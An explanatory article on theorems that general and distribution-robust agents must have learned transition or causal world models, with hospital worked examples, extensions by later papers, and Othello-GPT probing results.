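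Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, avoid such strong assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. But the observer chooses the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. This lets the theorem cover simple artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

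### Goals made of sub-goals

Richens and colleagues aim to show the stronger result that an agent's policy determines an approximate transition model, with a known limit on its error. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

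The simplest goal in their theorem is a set of target states or actions to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these, and its *depth* n is the length of the list. A composite goal offers several lists, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

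An agent with *failure rate* δ must achieve every composite goal of depth up to n with a probability at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy for that goal. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. Unlike the earlier analysis of grounded agents, this definition doesn't assume that the agent maximises utility under a model of its own.

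### How a first action reveals a probability

Suppose that an overseer wants to find out what such an agent has learned about untreated severe patients, whose true probability of recovery is 0.3. The overseer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Press button A. Then, of the next 25 severe patients who go untreated, at most k recover.
- Press button B. Then, of the next 25 severe patients who go untreated, more than k recover.

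The agent only has to find each patient "eventually", so it can wait as long as necessary. The best chance of success with either button therefore depends only on the recovery probability. The number of recoveries follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a weighted coin.

| k | Chance that at most k recover | Chance that more than k recover | Button that an agent with δ = 0.1 presses |
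|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | B |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Either |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | A |

At k = 7, the smaller chance is more than 0.9 times the larger, so either button is good enough. Only B is good enough at k = 6, and only A at k = 8. The overseer raises k from zero until the agent first presses A, then divides that k by 25, which gives an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32. The overseer needs only the agent's first action, so no patient has to go untreated. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

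Each patient adds two sub-goals (finding the patient and getting the outcome) and the button adds one, so a goal with 25 patients has a depth of 51.

### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of a transition probability P is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The value of k at which the agent switches buttons can't be far from the average number of successes, because when k is far from that average, one button is a much better choice. The bound then follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a count falls far from its average.

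| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.063 |
| 501 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The bound can be loose. For the untreated patients it is 0.097, but the estimate was off by only 0.02.

Greater goal depth can offset a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9) has the same bound as one with δ = 0.1 if its goals are about nine times as deep. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that achieves any nonzero fraction of the best policy's success rate on very long tasks must have learned a very accurate model.

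The error bound is weak for rare transitions. At a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is about twice that probability. Suppose that 1 in 100 treated severe patients has a dangerous allergic reaction. The chance that none of 25 such patients has a reaction is 78%, so an agent that considers the reaction impossible still presses the best button for every value of k.

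Other goals could expose the mistake. For example, the probability that seven treated severe patients in a row recover is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. An agent that has to choose between bringing about one reaction and seven recoveries in a row needs to know that the reaction is slightly more likely. But Richens and colleagues note that at any finite depth, some transitions can be so rare that the agent need not learn them.

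### Recovering models from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then queried them using a simplified version of the procedure. Every agent failed some goals completely, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still recovered models with fairly low average error.

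| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 100 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions reduced the error up to a depth of about 100. Beyond that, only more training reduced it much, presumably because the remaining error came from the agent's own mistakes about the environment.

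Each agent in this experiment planned with an explicit transition model learned from its training steps, although the procedure used only the agent's choices. The results show that the procedure can extract a model from an agent that has one, even if the agent fails some goals. The experiment didn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Agents with only immediate goals

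Richens and colleagues also prove that agents don't need such a model if every goal must be achieved at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its behavior gives no information about the size of any single transition probability.

An agent trying to get a severe patient to recover at the next step needs to know only that the drug works better than no treatment. It would make the same choice if the recovery rates were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.3. With an immediate goal, the agent compares different actions for reaching the same target, so its choice shows which action is better. With the two-button goals, it compares the success and failure of a single action, which shows how likely success is. These goals need more than one step because the agent has to commit to one of the two outcomes before it acts.

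### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem covers agents that never randomise and see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that tosses a fair coin between A and B always succeeds with probability one half, because the chances for the two buttons add up to 1. That is at least half of the best possible probability, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could pass every test of this kind while knowing nothing about the environment. For failure rates below 0.5, Cifuentes proves a bound that also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but is larger than the bound for agents that don't randomise. With 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, it is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 without randomising.

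The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It works because the goals still refer to the true states. Suppose the agent in the example cannot tell severe patients from mild ones but still has to choose between the two buttons. It can treat patients at random until enough severe ones have gone untreated, without knowing which they were. But to choose the right button at the start, it must know how often untreated severe patients recover.

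Cifuentes points out that an agent can achieve such a goal without realising it, and that the result may fail if the agent also has to be quick. The result does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In the hospital example, goals about treatment and recovery but not severity would reveal only the average recovery rates, 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers this case and notes that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal of limited depth, so we can no longer infer the transition model from an agent's competence. Nayebi proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that have different implications for the futures its tasks depend on.

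Cifuentes also reduces the number of alternatives in each goal. With 25 patients, the two-button goal covers 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sequences of successes and failures, while each of Cifuentes's goals offers only two, a run of successes or a run of failures. For example, if the recovery probability is 0.3, an optimal agent would rather aim for one recovery than for four failures to recover in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.24), but would rather aim for three failures in a row (0.34) than for one recovery. These two choices place the recovery probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

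For agents that don't randomise and have a fixed failure rate below 0.5, the error now shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. The theorem therefore applies to agents that are good at far fewer and simpler goals than the original version required.

### Competence that varies from goal to goal

Requiring a single failure rate for all goals is still demanding, because small shortfalls compound over many sub-goals. An agent that is 1% worse than the best policy at each of 51 independent sub-goals completes all of them only 60% as often. To keep its failure rate at 0.1, it could be only about 0.2% worse at each.

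*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some agents can't meet the requirement. If an agent is not optimal, never randomises and chooses its actions from the present state and goal alone, then for any limit below 1, its failure rate exceeds that limit on some sufficiently deep goal. The result doesn't cover agents that remember their earlier steps, and many sequential goals require such memory.

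Nayebi's solution is to limit the average shortfall instead of the worst one, which also allows for agents that randomise. But the resulting bound on the model's average error never falls below the average shortfall, however deep the goals are, so an agent with an average shortfall of 0.1 could be completely wrong about one transition in ten.

Lu and colleagues instead check the agent one transition at a time. They ask it questions much like those with the two buttons, and certify a transition if the agent's answers are consistent with that transition's true probability. For certified transitions, they prove a tighter bound when the failure rate is small. In one comparison at n = 100, their bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the bound from Richens and colleagues.

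They also tested whether the agent planned more reliably with certified transitions, using a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An agent can thus have an accurate model of the parts of its environment that some tasks require and a poor model of the rest. But to tell these parts apart, the overseer must already know the true transition probabilities or have good estimates of them.

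### Does the agent use the model?

According to Richens and colleagues, their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy their assumptions. The overseer could recover the same transition probabilities by querying the table, although nothing in it makes predictions.

No real agent could store such a table for more than a few goals, so a network that handles very many goals probably works out its answers more compactly. That is a reason to look for a model inside the network, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one in a recognisable form. Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, in which case its choices reveal less than it has learned.

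Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem supports this as a claim about what a general agent must have learned. It doesn't rule out model-free training, which could produce a general agent as long as the policy learned the same information about the dynamics. Learning such a policy must then be at least as hard as learning the dynamics, which removes one of the main reasons for avoiding a model.

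The policy also reveals only a transition model. As the X and Y example showed, a transition model doesn't generally determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and Richens and Everitt needed a separate theorem for agents that cope with changed environments. A transition model isn't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions either.

### Models that preserve only values

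An agent with a single task can plan well using a model that gets most of the environment wrong. Suppose 40% of severe patients who receive the drug recover quickly, 10% recover slowly and 50% do not recover. A model that swaps the first two figures misplaces 30% of the probability. But if the hospital cares only about whether patients recover, the model still gives the correct value for the drug, 0.5.

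DeepMind's MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a model of this kind. Its training rewards accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and how well the game will turn out, but not of what the board or screen will look like. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues described the general idea as *value equivalence*. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if planning steps that use them give the same results in both. When the rewards are correct, it is enough that

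Σ P̂(s'|s,a) v(s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')

for every state, action and value function v in the set, where P̂ is the model and both sums run over all next states.

Each additional goal adds value functions that the model has to compute correctly. If the hospital also wants to free beds quickly, quick recoveries become worth more than slow ones, and the model with the swapped figures gives the wrong value. With enough different goals, only the true transition probabilities satisfy every equation. A general agent therefore needs an accurate transition model, whereas a specialist can do without one because its model only has to give the right values for a few goals.

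Some agents need even less than correct values. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) call two environments *control-equivalent* if the same actions are nearly optimal in both, for every relevant goal and state, so an agent can treat them as the same. If a second hospital's drug raised severe patients' chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.9, rather than to 0.5, an agent that only chose treatments could use the same policy in both hospitals.

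But suppose the drug harmed patients in the second hospital, and the agent had to work out from experience which hospital it was in. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both hospitals must have different memories in each by the time it chooses a treatment. For example, the distributions of its memory in the two hospitals must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the right treatment is better by 0.2, the agent always reaches the choice, its overall shortfall is at most 0.02, and discounting is negligible.

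Such a memory might record only which hospital the agent is in. Yamin and colleagues prove that the memory also contains an approximate transition model if one can use it to estimate the value of every action for a rich enough set of test goals. This condition is an additional assumption, because an agent can choose well without being able to estimate how much worse the rejected actions are.

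## Does coping with changed environments require a causal model?

An agent that achieves many goals in one fixed environment must have learned that environment's transition probabilities. But those probabilities may not determine what happens after someone changes the environment. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, however it was built or trained.

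Earlier theory left this question open. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out which causal knowledge lets an agent carry conclusions from one environment to another, but only for agents whose assumptions are all about causal structure. Neural networks also exploit other regularities, and Richens and Everitt point out that these might have been enough to find good policies without any causal knowledge. Their theorems therefore assume nothing about how the agent reaches its decisions.

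### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal Bayesian network with three kinds of variable: decisions, utilities and chance variables. The agent's policy, not the network, supplies the probabilities for a decision. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides. The utility is a known function of its parents, and the agent tries to maximize its expected value. Richens and Everitt consider diagrams with one decision and one utility. The chance variables include every common cause, whether or not the agent can observe it.

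Suppose a program at the hospital reads a nurse's note on each patient and labels the patient severe or mild. The label is the decision, and severity and the note are chance variables. The utility is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Arrows run from severity to the note, from the note to the label, and from both severity and the label to the utility. As before, half of the patients are severe, and the note is correct for 80% of patients in each group. The best policy is to copy the note. But if only 10% of patients were severe, only 31% of those with a "severe" note would be severe, and the best policy would be to label everyone mild.

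The theorems rest on two assumptions about the task:

- **The task is unmediated.** The decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility. A label doesn't change how ill a patient is, so the labelling task qualifies.
- **The task is domain dependent.** At least two distributions of the chance variables have different best policies.

The hospital's original decision, whether to give the drug, is mediated because the drug affects recovery. This decision also shows why domain dependence matters. With the recovery rates in the original table, giving everyone the drug is best for any mix of severe and mild patients, so an agent could cope with any change in the mix without knowing what the mix is.

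### Which changes count

Richens and Everitt model each change as an intervention. In a *local intervention*, a variable's usual causes first produce a value, and a fixed rule f then replaces that value without looking at any other variable. In symbols,

P(v|pa; σ) = the sum of P(v′|pa) over all values v′ for which f(v′) = v,

where σ is the intervention and pa stands for the values of the variable's parents. If f sends every value to x, the result is the familiar do(x). Other rules leave the variable dependent on its causes. For example, a software fault might swap "severe" and "mild" in every note, or somebody might move every object in a robot's surroundings a metre to the left.

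More general changes, such as making Y depend on X in a new way, are impossible if Y already causes X, because the arrows would form a loop. Specifying which of these changes are possible would therefore require already knowing the graph, which the theorem is supposed to recover.

A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, a new medicine that turns 60% of severe cases mild acts as a mixture that makes a case mild with probability 0.6 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.4. Mixtures can produce any distribution of the chance variables, but they don't cover changes that add new variables or affect which patients enter the data.

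### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about an agent that chooses the best policy after every mixture of local interventions on the chance variables, including when some of its inputs are missing. For almost all causal influence diagrams that satisfy the two assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility.

As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have probability zero. One exception is a task where expected utility depends only on the average of Y, and a variable X changes only how widely Y varies. Changing X never affects the best decision, so the agent can ignore X.

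Theorem 2 allows the agent's expected utility to fall short of the best achievable by up to δ after each shift. The policies then determine an approximate causal model whose errors, for small δ, grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph has no false arrows, but it may lack arrows whose effects are too small to distinguish from the errors.

Theorem 3 is the converse. A causal Bayesian network that includes all common causes is enough to find the best policy after any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the network's variables. If the network's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the policy's regret is at most proportional to ε. Together, Theorems 2 and 3 imply that an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret under all these shifts.

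### How a switch reveals a probability

The key step in the proof is to mix two shifts and see when the agent changes its decision. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1. An agent that observes neither must choose a decision D, also 0 or 1, and earns 1 if D matches Y and 0 otherwise. An overseer knows this rule but doesn't know how X and Y are related. The overseer can describe any shift to the agent and see what it chooses.

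In the real environment, Y is 0 with probability 0.7 if somebody sets X to 0, and with probability 0.1 if they set it to 1. When the overseer announces do(X = 0), the agent chooses D = 0, which shows only that Y is more likely to be 0 than 1 under that intervention.

To learn the exact probability, the overseer mixes do(X=0) with a shift whose result is certain, namely forcing Y to 1. The environment undergoes do(X=0) with probability q and the forced value with probability 1 − q. The expected utilities are

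D = 0: 0.7q

D = 1: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

D = 1 is better when q is small, and D = 0 is better when q is close to 1. The two are equal at q = 1/1.4 = 5/7, so the agent switches there. The overseer doesn't know the 0.7, so they write p in its place and solve pq = 1 − pq, which gives p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

Under do(X=1), the agent prefers D = 1, so the overseer mixes this shift, with probability q, with forcing Y to 0. The expected utility is 0.9q for D = 1 and 0.1q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q for D = 0. The agent switches decisions at q = 1/1.8 = 5/9, so under do(X=1), Y is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

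| Shift | Mixed with | Weight at the switch | Chance that Y = 0 after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | Y forced to 1 | 5/7 | 0.7 |
| do(X = 1) | Y forced to 0 | 5/9 | 0.1 |

Setting X changes the probability of Y, so X must affect Y. The example's probabilities come from a workshop draft, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). The draft describes the utility as "D AND Y", but its numbers fit a reward for matching D to Y.

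Like the two buttons for agents with many goals, the forced value gives the overseer a known quantity to compare with the unknown one, and the agent's choice shows which is larger. Richens and Everitt estimate the value of q at which the agent switches decisions by trying random values of q and counting how often the agent picks the decision that suits the forced value. With 1,000 tries, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.014.

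### Working back through the graph

The rest of the proof repeats this step, starting from the utility and moving upstream. The overseer knows the utility function, so it knows which variables influence the utility directly and can find their probabilities first. These probabilities help it find those of the variables one step further back.

In the example, the overseer now knows how Y responds to X but not how often X is 0. If nobody intervenes, Y is 0 with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × P(X=0). By mixing "no change" with forcing Y to 1 or 0, the overseer might find that this probability is 0.4. P(X=0) would then be (0.4 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.5.

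With more variables, the overseer holds every variable fixed except those on one path to the utility, then changes the fixed variables one at a time. If the next variable on the path changes too, the variable the overseer changed is one of its direct causes. A variable with more than two values needs an extra local intervention, which keeps one value and merges all the others into a second. Some variables influence the utility only by influencing what the agent observes. For these, the overseer lets the agent see the relevant observation and hides the rest.

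Richens and Everitt find it surprising that the responses of one variable, the decision, reveal all the causal relations upstream of the utility, including those between variables the agent never observes. They give the example of two diseases that doctors can cure but cannot detect directly. A doctor decides whether to give pain relief, which works better for some combinations of the diseases than for others. An observer could learn whether one disease causes the other by curing one disease at a time and watching how the doctor's prescriptions adapt.

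### Imperfect agents

An agent with regret up to δ may pick either of two decisions when their expected utilities differ by no more than δ, so it can switch early or late. With δ = 0.1, the switch at 5/7 (about 0.71) could come anywhere between 0.64 and 0.79. The table shows what the overseer might conclude from such agents in the example.

| Largest regret after any shift | Estimated chance that Y = 0 after do(X = 0) | Estimated chance that Y = 0 after do(X = 1) |
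|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 to 0.88 | 0 to 0.25 |

An overseer who knows δ can allow for these errors. In this example, the overseer can always be certain that X affects Y if δ is below about 0.23, but might have to leave the arrow out if δ is larger.

Estimation errors grow for causes further upstream. To find P(X=0), the overseer divided by 0.6, the strength of X's effect on Y, which also divides any error by 0.6. Three links of that strength would multiply the error by 1/0.6³, or about 4.6, even if the overseer knew the links exactly. The error is still proportional to δ, as Theorem 2 states, but the multiplier can be large for distant or weak causes, so an agent can have low regret and still know little about them.

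*proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a detailed walkthrough on the forum LessWrong, argues that Theorem 2 also needs three assumptions that its proof leaves unstated:

- The agent doesn't randomise, even when it isn't optimal.
- Its regret is at most δ for each thing it might observe, and not just on average.
- Near the true switch point, its choice changes once instead of jumping back and forth.

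In the matching example, only the ban on randomising matters. The agent has no observations to average over, and it can switch back and forth between the two decisions only where they are within δ of each other. The share of queries that the overseer counts therefore stays within the same limits.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, X and Y. They drew the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between X and Y at random. The simulated agent chose the better decision unless the other was within the regret bound, in which case it picked one at random. They measured the bound relative to the difference between the decisions' expected utilities before any shift.

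With a bound of 30% of that difference, the method still found the correct causal graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the direction. The error rate appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret, so typical errors were milder than the worst case suggests. But the agents were formulas with built-in knowledge of the environment, and the graphs had only two variables. The simulation therefore shows that the method tolerates mistakes, but not whether trained networks become robust enough for it to apply.

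### When actions change the environment

The assumption of an unmediated task excludes most of what reinforcement learning agents do, because their actions change their environment. A self-driving car affects the traffic around it, and a drug given by a hospital affects the patient's recovery. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to hold without this assumption, because it mainly simplified the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model in mediated tasks too.

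In Ceriscioli and Mohan's version of the matching example, the decision also affects X. The calculation stays the same because each shift sets X or Y from outside, which blocks the decision's influence on Y. Their LearnCID algorithm applies the same idea to larger graphs. It works back from the utility, finds switch points and uses them to fill in the arrows and probability tables. An overseer who already knows the causes of some variables can give them to the algorithm as a starting point.

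A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan), lists the algorithm's assumptions. It covers only agents that choose optimally after every shift. The overseer must know all the variables and the utility function, and the variables must include all common causes, with no effects that exactly cancel out. Three other requirements are more restrictive:

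- The overseer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else causes them, and their probability tables.
- The decision affects the utility directly, as well as through the environment.
- No decision is best for every combination of values of the utility's other direct causes.

In the hospital, the drug directly affects recovery, so the overseer would have to supply the recovery table. The algorithm could then infer only how common severe illness is. The other two requirements also conflict here. If the utility is recovery alone, the drug has no direct effect on it. If the hospital subtracts the drug's cost from the utility, the drug does have a direct effect, but for any fixed result, withholding the drug is better because it saves that cost. Many tasks with penalties for actions and rewards for results have this form. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the last requirement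 as sufficient to make the best policy depend on the environment, so a weaker condition may be enough.

The algorithm is also slow. In the worst case, the number of switch points it has to find grows as n²bⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any variable can take. For 20 variables with two values each, this is about 400 million. LearnCID is better suited to proving that the information is present than to extracting it from a large system.

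### Tasks with many steps

Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the method to partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. They put two consecutive steps into one diagram, with a separate copy of every variable for each step. They treat the earlier decision as a chance variable that follows a fixed policy, and the algorithm queries the agent about the later decision.

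For an agent that meets the conditions, this recovers the whole transition model, the arrows between steps and the arrows within a step. The transition model alone could not determine the arrows within a step in the example of two variables that change together. The overseer also needs less prior knowledge, because it only has to know the decision's effects within the same step. If the hospital recorded recovery the day after treatment, the overseer could work out the drug's effect instead of having to know it in advance.

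This works for every pair of steps only if the transition probabilities never change. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of an agent that irrigates a farm. On two consecutive days in the rainy season, the soil is already saturated, so irrigation would appear to have no effect on moisture. The overseer would have to repeat the procedure for the dry season or add the date to the state.

When several agents share an environment, the overseer can also recover the causal model from the choices of just one robust agent, by treating the other agents' decisions as chance variables. The overseer can then calculate the best policies for all the other agents.

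### Does the agent have to know what changed?

In all these theorems, the agent receives a description of the shift before it decides. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a companion post to the walkthrough of the proof, calls this unnatural because the description arrives through a channel outside the causal graph, whereas real agents detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the environment.

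Richens and Everitt reply that coping with a known shift is strictly easier than coping with an unknown one. An agent that copes without a description of the shift would also cope if given one, because it could ignore the description. The theorem would therefore apply to that agent too, so it must have learned a causal model.

The reply is correct, but it applies only to agents that can detect the shift in some other way. In the matching example, the agent observes nothing. If somebody may have forced Y to either value and the agent gets no description, any policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, however much causal knowledge the agent has. An agent that has to discover the change also needs time and informative observations, and in a hospital, patients may be harmed in the meantime.

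Later work doesn't give the agent the description. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent keeps a joint estimate of the current state and of which environment it is in, and updates that estimate as it acts. The two-hospital result from Yamin and colleagues fits this setting too, since their agent has to infer which environment it is in from its own experience. Yamin and colleagues also ask when that experience is enough to recover how the environment responds to interventions.

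### Coping with fewer changes

The theorems require an agent to cope with shifts in every variable that influences the utility, in every combination. No real system has shown anything like this. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation and expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full network.

If the agent in the matching example copes only with shifts that set X, the overseer can conclude that X affects Y, but not how strongly. When X is 0 with probability w, Y is 0 with probability 0.1 + 0.6w, so the agent switches decisions at w = 2/3, where that probability reaches 0.5. The agent would switch at the same point if Y were 0 with probability 0.6 when X is 0 and 0.3 otherwise, instead of 0.7 and 0.1, because 0.3 + 0.3 × 2/3 is also 0.5. An agent that believed these wrong numbers would still make the best choice after every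 shift in X.

The agent might need to know even less. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.7, D = 0 would be best whatever happened to X, and the agent could cope with all these shifts without knowing that X exists. So what an agent must learn depends on which changes affect its best decision. An overseer who has tested an agent on some shifts can infer that it has the knowledge those shifts require, but has no guarantee about the rest.

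The proof sometimes hides observations from the agent, which Richens and Everitt count as a local intervention. The companion post's author disagrees, because hiding an observation removes an arrow into the decision, whereas a local intervention on the observed variable would also affect everything else downstream of it. Adding missing inputs to the list of changes makes the proof work, but the agent then has to cope with those too.

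### Can the agent learn the model?

The theorems describe what a robust agent must have learned, but they don't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data don't identify the causal model, an agent can't learn it and so can't be robust. They say that adapting a predictor to new conditions involves a hidden causal discovery problem.

In the labelling task, records of notes and severity are enough to learn how often the two agree, but not which causes the other. The direction matters if a software fault writes "severe" in every note. A program that has learned that severity causes the note should ignore the note from then on, while one that has learned the reverse would predict that 80% of patients are severe cases.

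Some extra data could help. For example, the hospital might collect notes from a ward where it knows that fewer patients are severe, without recording each patient's severity. If "severe" notes are also rarer there, severity must influence the notes. The agent might also start with a correct assumption about the causal direction, or learn it by experiment. But if some data provably can't identify a causal structure, then an agent with only those data provably can't cope with all the shifts that depend on that structure.

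### Information without reasoning

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent's policy is *informationally equivalent* to a causal model, which means that anyone who can query the policy can answer the same causal questions as someone who has the model. The companion post objects to calling this a "world model" because, in its author's view, the term implies a separate part of the agent that represents the world and that the agent consults when it decides. The theorem concerns only behaviour. Similarly, in decision theory, a person with consistent preferences among bets behaves as if maximising a utility function, but need not have one in their head.

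The same objection applied to the theorem about many goals, where a table of good actions would have met the conditions. Here a table could not list a separate answer for each mixture, because q can take infinitely many values, but it could list the points at which the decision switches. In the matching example these are 5/7 and 5/9, which are the two causal probabilities in another form. An agent that stored them would have the causal information but no procedure for answering a new question, such as what to do if the reward changed.

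The method's results also depend on the variables the overseer has to choose in advance, and the agent may divide up the world differently. The companion post therefore suggests that the method reveals what an agent's behaviour implies about the causal relations among the overseer's variables.

The objection limits what the theorem shows about an agent's internal workings, but doesn't weaken the conclusion that the agent must somehow have acquired the information. Richens and Everitt claim no more than this when they describe their result as independent of training and architecture. To find out whether a network reasons with a causal model, researchers have to look inside it or test it on questions that its training didn't cover.

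### New goals and new environments

An agent that copes with new goals needs less causal knowledge than one that copes with new environments. Suppose again that X and Y are each 1 half of the time and agree 90% of the time. The agent's decision affects neither, and nobody intervenes. For any utility function U, the expected utility of decision d is then

Σ P(x,y) U(d,x,y),

summed over all values of x and y. The agent can find the best decision for every possible goal if it knows the joint distribution P(x,y). That distribution is the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so no set of goals can force the agent to learn the direction.

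Even a single goal can require a causal model once the environment changes. In the earlier ticket example, an agent that can bet on Y after somebody forces X to 1 has to know the causal direction between X and Y to choose correctly.

The same difference appears when the agent's actions affect its environment, because competence at many goals then requires only a transition model. Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem and the one by Richens and Everitt point to an "agential version" of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different abilities require different levels of causal knowledge.

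| What the agent copes with | What its choices determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal in one environment | The joint distribution, or the transition model if its actions affect the state | The direction of arrows between variables that change together |
| One goal after every shift | The causal Bayesian network upstream of the goal | Most counterfactuals |

Richens and Everitt show that an agent that copes with every shift for one goal has enough information for other goals. The agent's policies determine the causal network (Theorem 1), and that network determines the best policy for any other utility that depends on the same variables (Theorem 3). They suggest this could help explain how training on a narrow objective in many environments produces general abilities, although an agent might have the information and still be unable to use it for a new goal.

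Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, as long as the new goals concern variables that influence the original goal. The labelling program could cope with every shift that affects its accuracy without knowing how many beds the hospital has free, but an agent that might have to allocate beds would need that number.

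## What have trained systems been found to learn?

The theorems in the last two sections apply to agents that already perform well across many goals or many changes. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such an agent, so researchers need experiments to find out what it produces. In the experiments below, they trained networks to predict moves, turns, positions, video frames or words, then checked whether the networks had learned the rules behind the data.

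How much a test can establish depends on what changes between training and testing.

| Test | Version in the hospital | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Predict recovery for new patients of the same doctors | Accurate conditional probabilities | The drug's effect, if severity is missing |
| Altered actions | Predict recovery when a coin flip assigns the drug | The effects of those actions | Responses to other changes |
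| Altered environment | Introduce the medicine that makes every case mild | The effects of that change | Changes that nobody tested |
| Replay of the same case | Rerun a simulated patient without the drug, with the same hidden noise | That simulator's counterfactual | Whether real patients' noise works the same way |

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, each move places a disc and flips the opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening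 moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

To test whether the network keeps track of the board, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, while similar probes on an untrained network got at least 25% wrong. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% wrong even on the trained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the network does represent the board linearly, but it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with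 up to 99% accuracy.

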